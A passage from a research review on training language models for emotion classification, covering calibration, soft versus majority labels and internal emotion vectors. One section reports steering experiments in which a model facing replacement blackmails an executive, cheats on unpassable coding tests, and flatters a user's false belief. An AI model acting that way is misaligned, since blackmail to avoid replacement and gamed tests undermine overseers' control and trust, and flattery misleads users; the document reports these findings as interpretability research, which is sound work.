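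This outcome is common but not inevitable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes classifiers' greater overconfidence, compared with pretrained language models, to when training stops. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on texts outside the training data rises. People who train classifiers usually watch the error rate instead, which can keep falling while that loss rises. Someone who fine-tunes a language model on emotion labels and keeps the most accurate version is doing the same.

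Studies disagree about how much fine-tuning harms a language model's calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that calibration became significantly worse after instruction tuning, the form of SFT that teaches models to follow requests. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared the first and last epochs of SFT across 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. Calibration became worse in 110 of them, but only two of those changes were statistically significant. It could also change sharply from one epoch to the next. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that, on decision tasks, SFT gave better calibration than reinforcement learning, which produced more accurate but overconfident models.

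All these studies measure confidence against one accepted answer, so even their best result would not show whether a model's confidence matches how people divide over an emotion. In the earlier example, a model perfectly calibrated to the majority labels would assign a probability of 0.68 to the more common emotion when people divide 60 to 40.

### Narrower answers after fine-tuning

SFT may also make language models' outputs less varied. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with one worked solution per problem. Across many sampled answers to each test problem, the entropy of the final answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85, while the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 48.1% to 62.4%.

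They attribute the narrowing to the loss, which does not reward valid solutions other than the reference. They add that this need not narrow a model's answers, but can when the model's capacity is limited or training goes on too long. Their own training record fits the second condition, since the loss on new problems rose from a low of 0.44 at step 1,000 to 0.98 by step 5,000, even as accuracy kept rising.

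This is indirect evidence about emotion, because the targets were long solutions rather than single words and there was no human disagreement for the model to match. An entropy of 0.85 therefore can't be too low or too high for a mathematics problem in the way it could be for a message whose readers disagree about its emotion. A mathematics problem has one correct final answer, so some of the drop in entropy could be an improvement, with the model giving fewer wrong answers. Better accuracy does not explain the whole drop, because a version trained by reinforcement learning solved slightly more problems (63.5%) and kept an entropy of 1.35.

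Open-ended writing is a somewhat closer comparison, since many different replies can be good. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on general instructions, each paired with one reference response, and tested them on two collections of writing prompts. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the fine-tuned model's responses to the same prompt overlapped more with one another than the original model's did. For Mistral-12B, the overlap score on short stories rose from 11.4 to 22.5 out of 100, while the quality rating rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. The narrowing therefore isn't confined to tasks with one right answer, though we can't infer from these results how a model's emotion probabilities would change.

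### Neural collapse

The loss also affects the last-layer activations, which the classification head multiplies by its weights to compute the scores. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after they made almost no errors on their training images. The loss is still above zero at that point, so training keeps changing the model. They found a very regular pattern in the last-layer activations and named it neural collapse.

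The activations for all training images of one class drew together until they almost coincided at the class's average. The averages of the different classes, measured from the centre of all of them, became equally long and equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approached

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The head's weight vector for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's average feature vector, so the classifier in effect chose the class with the nearest average.

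With the 28 GoEmotions categories, the cosine between any two would be −1/27, an angle of about 92 degrees, so anger would be as far from annoyance as from joy. A mildly angry comment and a furious one would have the same activations, and so would a comment that was angry and also a little sad. Fully collapsed activations would contain no information about intensity, mixed feelings or the similarity between emotions. The symmetry comes from the loss, which has no term that distinguishes one pair of categories from another. Collapse helps with ordinary classification. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images and resistance to small disturbances improved as it progressed.

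Emotion training rarely meets the conditions of that study. The researchers trained for 300 or 350 epochs on the same number of images per class, whereas the GoEmotions categories are very uneven in size. Similar comments in GoEmotions also carry different labels, so a model can't reach zero training error without memorising them. Finally, the researchers trained image classifiers from scratch, while pretrained language models already contain a good deal of information about emotion.

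A model that doesn't meet these conditions can still partly collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse happens by degrees and begins before the training error reaches zero. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that activations could collapse on training images without collapsing on new ones, and that in several settings more collapse was associated with worse results on new data or new tasks. Neural collapse is best understood as the direction in which long training on hard labels pushes a model. Researchers have to measure a language model's activations to find out how far it moves in that direction.

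### Repairs that keep one label

Developers who have only one label per text can still change the target or the loss. The simplest repair is label smoothing, which takes a small share $\epsilon$ of the probability away from the label and divides it equally among all $m$ categories:

$$t_k^{\epsilon} = (1-\epsilon)\,t_k + \frac{\epsilon}{m}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 28 categories, a text labelled "anger" gets a target of about 0.904 for anger and 0.0036 for each other emotion. The loss then reaches its minimum at finite scores, so ever greater certainty no longer lowers it. Huang and colleagues found that smoothing can preserve calibration during the SFT of language models but helps much less in some settings, which they link to the model's hidden size and vocabulary size.

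Label smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every text, whether or not readers disagreed about it. In the 60/40 example, it would lower the model's target for anger from 0.68 to 0.62, closer to the correct 0.60. But it would also lower the target for disgust from 0.32 to 0.29, further from the correct 0.40, and spread the remaining 0.09 across 26 emotions that no reader chose.

Smoothing showed the same weakness in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image experiment. Compared with majority labels, it brought the model's probabilities closer to the human votes on average, but made the model worse at being uncertain about the same pictures as people were. The correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of the votes was 0.29 with majority labels, 0.21 with smoothing and 0.39 with the full votes.

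Other methods let the uncertainty differ between texts. Xie and colleagues save a copy of the model from early in training and penalise the later model for moving away from the copy's probabilities, so a text that looked ambiguous at first remains so. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by $(1-q_y)^\gamma$ and so shrinks the gradient from examples the model already gets right. With $\gamma = 2$, the gradient is about 60% of its usual size when the labelled answer has a probability of 0.5, and about 3% at 0.9. Focal loss preserved more variety than cross-entropy in all 12 of their comparisons, and their own combined loss preserved still more, with slightly lower quality ratings in most cases. These methods can preserve some of the uncertainty a model already has, but they add no information about how readers of a particular message were divided, for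 example between anger and disgust.

Another group of methods uses the similarity between emotions. *Semantic alignment in hyperbolic space for fine-grained emotion classification* (Kumar and Toshniwal, 2025) places texts and emotion labels together in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This gives closely related categories more room to separate. A contrastive loss pulls each text towards its own label and pushes it away from the nearest wrong labels (six for GoEmotions). Training multiplies the cross-entropy by this contrastive loss, so a text has more weight when it lies far from its label or close to a wrong one.

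On GoEmotions without the neutral comments, the method raised accuracy from 63.2% to 66.7%. Accuracy was only 64.1% when texts were pushed away from randomly chosen wrong labels instead of the nearest ones, so the information about similarity helped. Gong, Yang and Shen (2025), in *A Triple-View Framework for Fine-Grained Emotion Classification with Clustering-Guided Contrastive Learning*, object that standard training treats emotion labels as "meaningless one-hot vectors", and give the model a written description of each emotion. Their loss also pushes the labels apart, most strongly those that the model often confuses. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.0%, and macro F1 from 54.9 to 58.2.

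Both methods make models better at choosing the label, but they use similarity to separate neighbouring emotions. Neither gives a model partial credit for answering "annoyance" when the label is "anger". Kumar and Toshniwal's weighting gives the most weight to texts that lie between two emotions, which probably include many that readers disagreed on. Because texts then count unequally, the averaging that led to 0.68 in the earlier example no longer holds exactly.

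To give partial credit for close answers, a developer could smooth the "anger" label unevenly, giving annoyance more of the spare probability than joy. The loss would then be lower for a model that predicted annoyance than for one that predicted joy. But every text labelled "anger" would get the same share of annoyance, even if all its readers found it furious.

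## Experiments comparing single labels with the full spread of votes

In theory, training on majority labels makes a model more certain than people are. Researchers can test how much this matters in practice by training one copy of a model on majority labels and another on vote distributions, then comparing both models' predictions with the votes on examples neither has seen. Omidi and Hansen did this for recorded speech. The experiments on language models are less direct, because they either use reinforcement learning or compare a trained model with untrained ones.

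### Two measures called JSD

Most of these studies measure the gap between a model and the votes with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p$ is the vote distribution, $q$ the model's distribution and $m$ the average of the two, then

$$D(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, also ranges from 0 to 1 but is larger everywhere in between. The table gives both for the message about the desk, which three readers labeled angry, one disgusted and one sad.

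| Model's prediction | Divergence | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 anger, 0.2 disgust, 0.2 sadness | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 anger, 0.075 disgust, 0.075 sadness | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Certain of anger | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Certain of sadness | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Certain of joy | 1 | 1 |

Researchers abbreviate both Jensen-Shannon divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance as "JSD". Inoshita and colleagues report the divergence, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the distance in *SHALA-LLM*, and Omidi and Hansen report a "JSD" without defining it. Each figure is therefore comparable only with others from the same paper.

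The table also shows that a model can get closer to the votes by moving its probability to the right emotion or by spreading its probability more as people do. Majority labels help with the first but can hurt the second, so their overall effect depends on how good the model was to begin with.

### One speech model with different targets

Omidi and Hansen trained a model to sort clips from MSP-Podcast 2.0 into nine categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, neutral, and "Other", for clips that are hard to place. The model has about 96 million parameters and is built on the pretrained speech model WavLM-Base.

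The experiments changed the training target but kept the architecture and training procedure the same. One version was trained on the emotion that most listeners chose as the main one, and another on the shares of all main-emotion votes, $P$. Two more also used the shares of the secondary emotions that listeners could add, $S$, in a weighted mix such as $0.9P + 0.1S$. The versions trained on vote shares used Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the loss instead of cross-entropy. The two losses differ only by the entropy of the votes, which the model cannot change, so the target is the only real difference between the versions.

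| Training target | JSD, Test 1 | Macro F1, Test 1 | JSD, Test 2 | Macro F1, Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | .322 | 28.7 | .340 | 26.3 |
| Main votes only | .203 | 28.4 | .211 | 21.0 |
| 90% main, 10% secondary | .189 | 29.2 | .199 | 28.2 |
| 80% main, 20% secondary | .235 | 29.4 | .239 | 21.6 |

Training on votes brought the model's predictions much closer to the listeners' votes on both test sets. Most of the improvement came from keeping the main votes, and a small share of secondary votes added a little more. Training on votes did not lower macro F1 on Test 1. The Test 2 scores are harder to interpret because they range from 21.0 to 28.2 for three very similar targets. Omidi and Hansen trained each version with one fixed random seed, so their confidence intervals cover variation from the choice of test clips but not variation between training runs.

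The two models had similar macro F1 scores on Test 1 but differed on "Other". The model trained on majority labels scored 22.8 on that category, while the model trained on votes, using the 90/10 mix, scored 1.4 and almost never recognised it. The model trained on votes did better on the eight named emotions. Since macro F1 counts all nine categories equally, the average for those eight is about 29.4 with majority labels and 32.7 with the mix.

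Omidi and Hansen suggest that a model trained on majority labels learns to use "Other" as a separate category for ambiguous clips, whereas a model trained on votes learns to divide its probability among the named emotions. They add that a low score on "Other" is not an advantage in itself. A listener who chose "Other" may have heard something that none of the eight names describes, and a model that never answers "Other" misses it.

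Their plot of the model's internal activations weakly supports the idea that votes teach a model which emotions are close. They used UMAP, which flattens many dimensions into two, and coloured each clip by the emotion the model predicted. With majority labels, "Other" fills a broad region, while with vote distributions, disgust lies between sadness and anger, and surprise borders on neutral, anger and happiness. The support is weak because flattening can distort distances, and because a model that predicts "Other" more often will show more of that colour, so the plot partly repeats the scores.

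Using the full spread of votes helped less with the most contested clips. On the third of clips with the highest entropy, macro F1 rose from 14.5 to 17.5 on Test 1 but only from 14.2 to 14.4 on Test 2. Macro F1 is a poor measure for these clips because it is computed against a single correct label, even when that label won only two of five votes.

Omidi and Hansen also tried starting with the less contested half of the clips and gradually adding the rest. This raised macro F1 on Test 1 to 34.8, the highest of any version, and left the match with the votes almost unchanged at .185. However, when they scored clips with low, medium and high entropy separately, F1 was lower than without this ordering. Because the results are mixed, they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

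### Whether the label or the majority vote does the harm

In the speech experiment, the majority-label model differed from the others in two ways. It received one category per clip, and that category was always the winner of a vote. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh separated these two factors in their experiment on small photographs. They trained one model on the full vote distribution, one on the majority label, and one on a single vote, redrawn for each picture at every epoch.

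The average loss against the human votes (lower is better) was 0.510 with full distributions, 0.505 with freshly drawn votes and 0.728 with majority labels. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so training with one label at a time is harmless if the labels vary as people's answers do. When the researchers gave each picture the votes from a different picture, accuracy fell to 12%, little better than guessing among ten categories. Varied labels therefore don't help unless they match the example.

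Their results also bear on the practical objection that most emotion datasets have too few votes per text to show how people divide. With only five votes per picture, the loss was 0.586 when the model trained on the vote shares and 0.565 when it cycled through the votes one at a time. Both are well below the 0.728 it reached with majority labels based on about 50 votes per picture. In this experiment, the model learned more from a rough estimate of how people divide than from a reliable majority label.

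In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on three tasks, two of which use text. They left large pretrained models unchanged, trained only a small classifier on top, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

| Task | Votes per example | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, vote distribution | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, vote distribution |
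|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Vote distributions improved the match between predictions and human votes on every task and never reduced accuracy significantly. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the reductions in its table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The models' uncertainty also followed people's more closely. For sentence inference, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the votes rose from 0.130 to 0.284, which is still weak.

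*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that models in some earlier studies may have become more accurate because collecting more votes also corrected wrong majority labels. The experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Omidi and Hansen do not have this problem, because both teams derived the majority labels and the distributions from the same votes.

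The results for emotion in text are less clear. Ohman and Koufakou trained classifiers on their annotated Hemingway sentences and found that hard labels could give the highest F1, while vote shares gave predictions closer to the annotators' answers. But their hard labels included every emotion that any annotator had chosen. If one of three annotators picked fear, the hard target for fear was 1, whereas a majority label would have excluded it. The experiment supports training on vote shares, but it doesn't test the usual practice of keeping only the emotion with the most votes.

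### Rewarding a language model for matching the votes

Wu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that accepts both text and speech, to write out a probability for every category, then trained it to make those probabilities resemble the votes. They used reinforcement learning rather than SFT, so the model had no correct answer to copy. Instead, it wrote four answers to each input, a formula gave each one a reward, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely.

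For an input with vote distribution $p$ and a written answer $\hat{p}$, the reward is

$$r = \tilde{H}(p)\,\bigl[1 - d_{JS}(\hat{p}, p)\bigr]$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, and $\tilde{H}(p)$ is the entropy of the votes divided by its maximum, so contested examples have larger rewards. With seven categories, $\tilde{H}(p)$ is 0.49 for the message about the desk. An answer that matches the votes exactly earns 0.49, one that gives anger a probability of 0.85 earns 0.37, and one that gives anger a probability of 1 earns 0.25.

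For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained another copy with a reward equal to the probability that the answer gives to the majority label. They also tested the distance reward without the entropy weight. The table shows the distance from the votes (lower is better), followed by macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Sentence inference | Podcast speech | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .375 / .473 | .640 / .266 | .681 / .345 |
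| Majority reward | .477 / .650 | .580 / .233 | .542 / .591 |
| Distance reward, no entropy weight | .192 / .686 | .550 / .276 | .449 / .544 |
| Distance reward with entropy weight | .181 / .758 | .544 / .301 | .465 / .589 |

On sentence inference, majority training made the model better at choosing the winning answer but worse at matching the votes. On both emotion datasets, it brought the model closer to the votes, probably because the untrained model was much worse at emotion. Its accuracy was 42% on the podcast clips and 36% on GoEmotions, compared with 60% on inference. Moving its probability to a more plausible emotion likely helped more than the extra certainty hurt. On the desk message, for example, a model certain of anger would be closer to the votes than one certain of joy.

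The distance reward did better than the majority reward on all three datasets. Its advantage was large for inference, modest for GoEmotions and small for podcast speech, where the distance fell only from .580 to .544. On GoEmotions, it didn't improve the choice of a single emotion. The full version had almost the same macro F1 (.589) as majority training (.591). The version without the entropy weight matched the votes best but had a lower macro F1 (.544).

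The entropy weight may have done less than these differences suggest. Before each update, the training method subtracts the average reward for that input and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

All four answers to an input share the same weight $\tilde{H}(p)$, which multiplies their rewards and the rewards' average and standard deviation. Because $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, the weight almost cancels out. But when every annotator agreed on an input, the weight is zero, so all four answers get zero reward and the model learns nothing from that input. Such inputs make up about 22% of the GoEmotions sample and 23% of the podcast sample. By the published formulas, then, the weight mainly removes unanimous examples. Wu and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the difference between the two distance rewards could also be due to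 chance.

The majority reward also differs from SFT in a way that makes majority training look worse. If 60% of a group of similar messages are labelled "anger" and 40% "disgust", cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives those labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Under the majority reward, those probabilities give an average reward of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, while complete certainty of anger gives 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty even when the labels of similar messages vary. Ordinary SFT on the same majority labels might well have produced probabilities closer to the spread of votes.

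The prompt for the podcast clips instructed the model to base its probabilities on how long, how intensely and how clearly each emotion was present, but the reward compared them with a different quantity, the share of listeners who chose each emotion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning that its probabilities were supposed to represent those shares.

The GoEmotions test is also coarser than the original dataset. Wu and colleagues merged the 27 emotions into six and kept the neutral label, so anger, annoyance and disapproval all became "anger". Three annotators who each chose a different one of these would count as unanimous. The result shows that a language model can learn how people divide between broad groups of emotions, but not whether it can do the same for similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

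The harm from training on majority labels is clearest in the inference results, which Wu and colleagues split by how much the annotators had disagreed. They measured the overlap between predictions and votes with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when two distributions are identical. After majority training, the coefficient was .970 on the sentence pairs with the least disagreement but .693 on those with the most, where the untrained model reached .844. Majority training thus did considerable harm where annotators disagreed, with no visible harm where they agreed. It is unclear whether emotion shows the same pattern, because the untrained model was much weaker on emotion.

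A model can become less certain without matching the split in people's answers. In one example, 45% of the annotators who read a pair of sentences about economists said that one sentence followed from the other, 38% saw a contradiction and 17% chose neither. The untrained model was certain of a contradiction. The trained model improved on this by spreading its probability over all three answers, but it gave 0.50 to "neither", the least popular answer.

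The two meanings of JSD also affect this paper's comparison with earlier work. On podcast speech, it lists .285 for an earlier system and .544 for SHALA-LLM, but the first figure is almost certainly a divergence and the second a distance. The earlier system's Bhattacharyya coefficient of .621 is too low for a distance of .285. Squaring SHALA-LLM's .544 gives a divergence of about .296, so the two systems are probably about equally close to the votes, although the listed figures make the earlier one look far closer.

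### A trained classifier and four untrained language models

Inoshita and colleagues tested how closely language models match annotators' votes without any emotion training. They chose 2,000 GoEmotions comments, a quarter with full agreement among annotators, half with partial agreement and a quarter with none. Four language models labelled each comment 40 times, at four settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The researchers compared the votes with the resulting distributions and with the probabilities from a RoBERTa model, a much smaller language model already fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

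| Model | Divergence from the votes | Correlation between model and human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | .299 | .471 |
| Qwen3-8B | .453 | .235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .558 | .228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .584 | .219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .587 | .204 |

The fine-tuned RoBERTa model's predictions were closer to the votes than the larger models' were, and its uncertainty better matched people's uncertainty about the same comments. This seems to favour label training, since a small model had apparently learned more about human disagreement from GoEmotions labels than larger models had from general training. How much the result favours single labels depends on how RoBERTa was trained and which comments it had seen.

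Inoshita and colleagues say they trained RoBERTa on the full GoEmotions training set, but they don't say how they handled comments with several labels. About one in six comments in that set has more than one label, so they almost certainly trained the model to assign several emotions to a text. Its result is therefore not evidence for single-label classification. They also didn't train a second RoBERTa on the vote distributions, so the experiment can't show whether hard or soft labels work better.

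The model had probably also been trained on many of the test comments. The researchers drew their sample from the whole dataset and mention no step to exclude comments used in training. The 500 comments without any agreement can't have been in the training set, because the original filter removed them. But about four in five of the comments that passed the filter went into training. Unless the sampling avoided these, RoBERTa had already been trained on roughly 1,200 of the 2,000 test comments and their labels.

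This matters most for the comments on which everyone agreed, where the label contains all the information in the votes. RoBERTa's divergence on them was .10, compared with .31 to .56 for the untrained models. Its overall divergence was .299, so its average on the other 1,500 comments must have been about .37. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that training mainly helped with unambiguous comments. Prior exposure probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since they describe RoBERTa's divergence as lower across the levels of agreement, which include the comments that the filter had removed. A test on new comments would show how much of the gap remains.

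Another possible explanation is that repeated answers measure a language model's uncertainty less precisely than RoBERTa's probabilities measure its own. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered Llama's divergence from .636 to .568 and Qwen's from .547 to .454, but even .454 is well above .299.

The untrained models GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama also chose disapproval more often, and neutral less often, than the annotators did. GoEmotions instructed its annotators to choose neutral when they were unsure, and a model can learn this convention from labelled examples. RoBERTa may therefore have partly learned how these 82 people used the form, which helps it predict their votes but not necessarily understand the writers.

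Qwen did the opposite and chose neutral too often. This helps explain why it came closest of the four, since neutral is a cautious answer that avoids large errors on average. Its uncertainty followed people's no better than GPT-5.4-mini's did, which is a reason to report the entropy correlation as well as the divergence.

Inoshita and colleagues then tried to correct the models' answers without further training. They learned each correction from some of the comments and tested it on the rest. One method made all of a model's probabilities either more even or more concentrated, and another subtracted the model's average error for each emotion. A third, isotonic regression, learned a separate curve for each emotion to convert the model's rates into human ones.

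Isotonic regression worked best for three models. It reduced the divergence by 12 to 14%, from .558 to .491 for GPT-5.4-mini, from .587 to .518 for Claude and from .584 to .500 for Llama. For Qwen it increased the divergence, and the best correction lowered it only from .453 to .449. These methods can correct a model's general tendency to choose disapproval too often, but not its errors about which particular comments people would find disapproving. That may be why all four models stayed far from RoBERTa's figure.

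The gap also depended on the emotion. The untrained models agreed with the annotators most on gratitude and love, which writers often name outright, and least on emotions such as approval and realization, which readers usually have to infer. Across the 28 categories, agreement between models and people correlated at 0.51 with a score for how openly a text's words reveal its emotion.

### What a direct test on language models would need

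None of these experiments uses SFT to train the same language model once on majority emotion labels and once on vote distributions. Omidi and Hansen changed only the training target, but they used a speech classifier. Wu and colleagues used a language model, but trained it with rewards. Inoshita and colleagues compared a trained classifier with models that had not been fine-tuned. *VoxEmo* fine-tuned two speech language models to write one emotion label, but it compared the spread of votes only with probabilities requested from models that had not been fine-tuned. It therefore can't show whether fine-tuning moved the two models closer to the votes or further away.

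A developer could run such a test with existing training methods. The training data could include the message about the desk five times, labeled "anger" three times and "disgust" and "sadness" once each. Cross-entropy averaged over the five copies equals cross-entropy against the vote distribution. To keep the dataset the same size, the developer could instead use a different reader's answer at each epoch, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did with photographs. The published GoEmotions votes are enough for either approach.

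A fair comparison would train a second copy of the model on the majority label for the same messages, for the same number of steps. It would also use several training runs and test both copies on messages neither had seen. Those messages should each have many more than five readers, because with only five, some of the measured gap between model and people comes from who happened to read the message.

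Even if training on vote distributions gave better results in this test, the model would have learned to predict how readers' votes split, including careless votes, rather than what the writer felt.

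## How models represent emotion internally, and what fine-tuning changes

A model that labels the message about the desk "anger" may still represent the sadness in it internally. Researchers can look for this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Most of this research is on models without specific training on emotion labels. It shows what a model already represents before single-label training, and so what that training could improve or damage.

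### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. If texts that express fear shift those numbers in a consistent way, researchers can measure that shift as a direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

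They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

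$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j}\bar{h}_j$$

Subtracting the overall average removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral text. They used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for most of their analyses.

To measure an emotion in a new text, they calculated how strongly the model's activations pointed along that emotion's vector. Messages that implied an emotion without naming it generally scored high on the expected vector. For example, a message about a dog's death activated the "sad" vector. Messages about betrayal activated several vectors at once, as expected if the model can represent mixed feelings.

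Other tests changed only a number in the message. In one, a user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The user sounds equally happy in both versions, so the vector was tracking the danger rather than the user's stated feeling. Activations also changed with the numbers in several other messages, which suggests the model holds information about intensity that a single emotion label leaves out.

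Sofroniew and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points differ most, to see how the 171 vectors were arranged. The main direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and emotions' positions on it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence. The next accounted for 15%, and positions on it correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Russell's two scales therefore appear in the model, but the two directions together account for only about 41% of the variation. Some of the rest is probably noise, and some must distinguish emotions that are equally unpleasant and equally intense.

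The researchers didn't find this arrangement surprising, and expected much simpler models of word meaning to show something similar. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) tested a version of this idea on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the fixed list of numbers that each model stores for every token, before any layer had processed the text. These vectors correlated at about 0.5 with ratings of valence, but at less than 0.2 with ratings of arousal. Two-thirds of the way through the models' layers, the correlations were 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. Much of the valence structure may therefore come from the words that happy and sad stories use, while arousal depends more on how the model combines them.

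Two people in a conversation may feel different things. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along almost unrelated directions. They also found that activations just before the model's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better than activations at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). Training a model to name the user's emotion may therefore have little effect on the activations that shape its reply.

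### Steering a model with its emotion vectors

A direction that tracks an emotion might still have no effect on what the model does. To find out, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha N\,\frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e\rVert}$$

Here $N$ is the typical size of the activations at that layer and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the emotion.

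Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario. The model plays a company's email assistant and learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail.

| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
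| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

They found a similar effect in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so checking only the emotional tone of its text would not have revealed a problem.

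Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence alone doesn't explain these effects. Mild steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it, apparently because it disrupted the model's planning and the model told the whole company about the affair instead. Fine-tuning that merged two unpleasant emotions, or mild anger with rage, could therefore affect a model's behaviour as well as its labels.

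Steering the model towards a pleasant emotion ("happy", "loving" or "calm") generally made it more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, and steering it away from these emotions made it harsher. In one test, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model politely suggests coincidence and proposes a way to check, but with strong steering towards "loving", it encourages the belief.

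Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, steered smaller open models to change which emotion they recognised in a text. They trained a small network to shift the activations towards a chosen emotion while preserving the rest of the meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on English texts, the share of answers naming the chosen emotion rose from 9% to 83%. In these experiments, emotion directions affected both how models read a text and how they acted. But steering can push activations further than ordinary text does, so these results don't show how much the directions usually influence behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues add that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

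### Broad groups and fine distinctions

The stories used to derive these vectors each expressed a clear emotion, whereas real comments are often short and ambiguous. Iyer and colleagues therefore studied the 36,308 single-label GoEmotions comments, using seven instruction-tuned models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model to identify the emotion in a comment and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt.

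They first grouped the activations without using the emotion labels, trying every number of groups from 2 to 35. In all seven models, two groups gave the clearest separation, and these largely corresponded to positive and negative emotion. The grouping matched the label for 78% to 84% of comments labeled positive or negative, with the two labels weighted equally.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations without changing the model. The table compares the two methods for the original categories and two simpler sets.

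| Categories | Groups needed to get close to the best match with the labels | Macro F1 of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 emotions and neutral | 13–17 | .360–.404 |
| Six emotions and neutral | 3–6 | .514–.556 |
| Positive, negative, ambiguous, neutral | 2–4 | .623–.654 |

The probes recovered a good deal of information about the 28 categories, even though the comments did not form 28 clear groups. They also did better than the models' own answers. Given the full list of labels, the six larger models reached a macro F1 of only .225 to .289. This comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on GoEmotions labels and could learn the annotators' habits, while the models had only the prompt.

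Related emotions overlapped most. In every model, fear and nervousness were among the three pairs, out of 378, that most often shared a group, and grief and sadness were among the top eleven. Iyer and colleagues call this overcompression, but only relative to the GoEmotions categories. Annotators' ratings also link fear and nervousness, so a model that places them close together has learned a real relationship between them.

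Anger and disgust also overlapped, although they are separate categories in the simpler set of six emotions. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found the two almost inseparable in all four models they plotted. Readers often hesitate between anger and disgust too, as the annotations of Hemingway showed. A developer who wants a model to separate the two more sharply should first check that people separate them that sharply.

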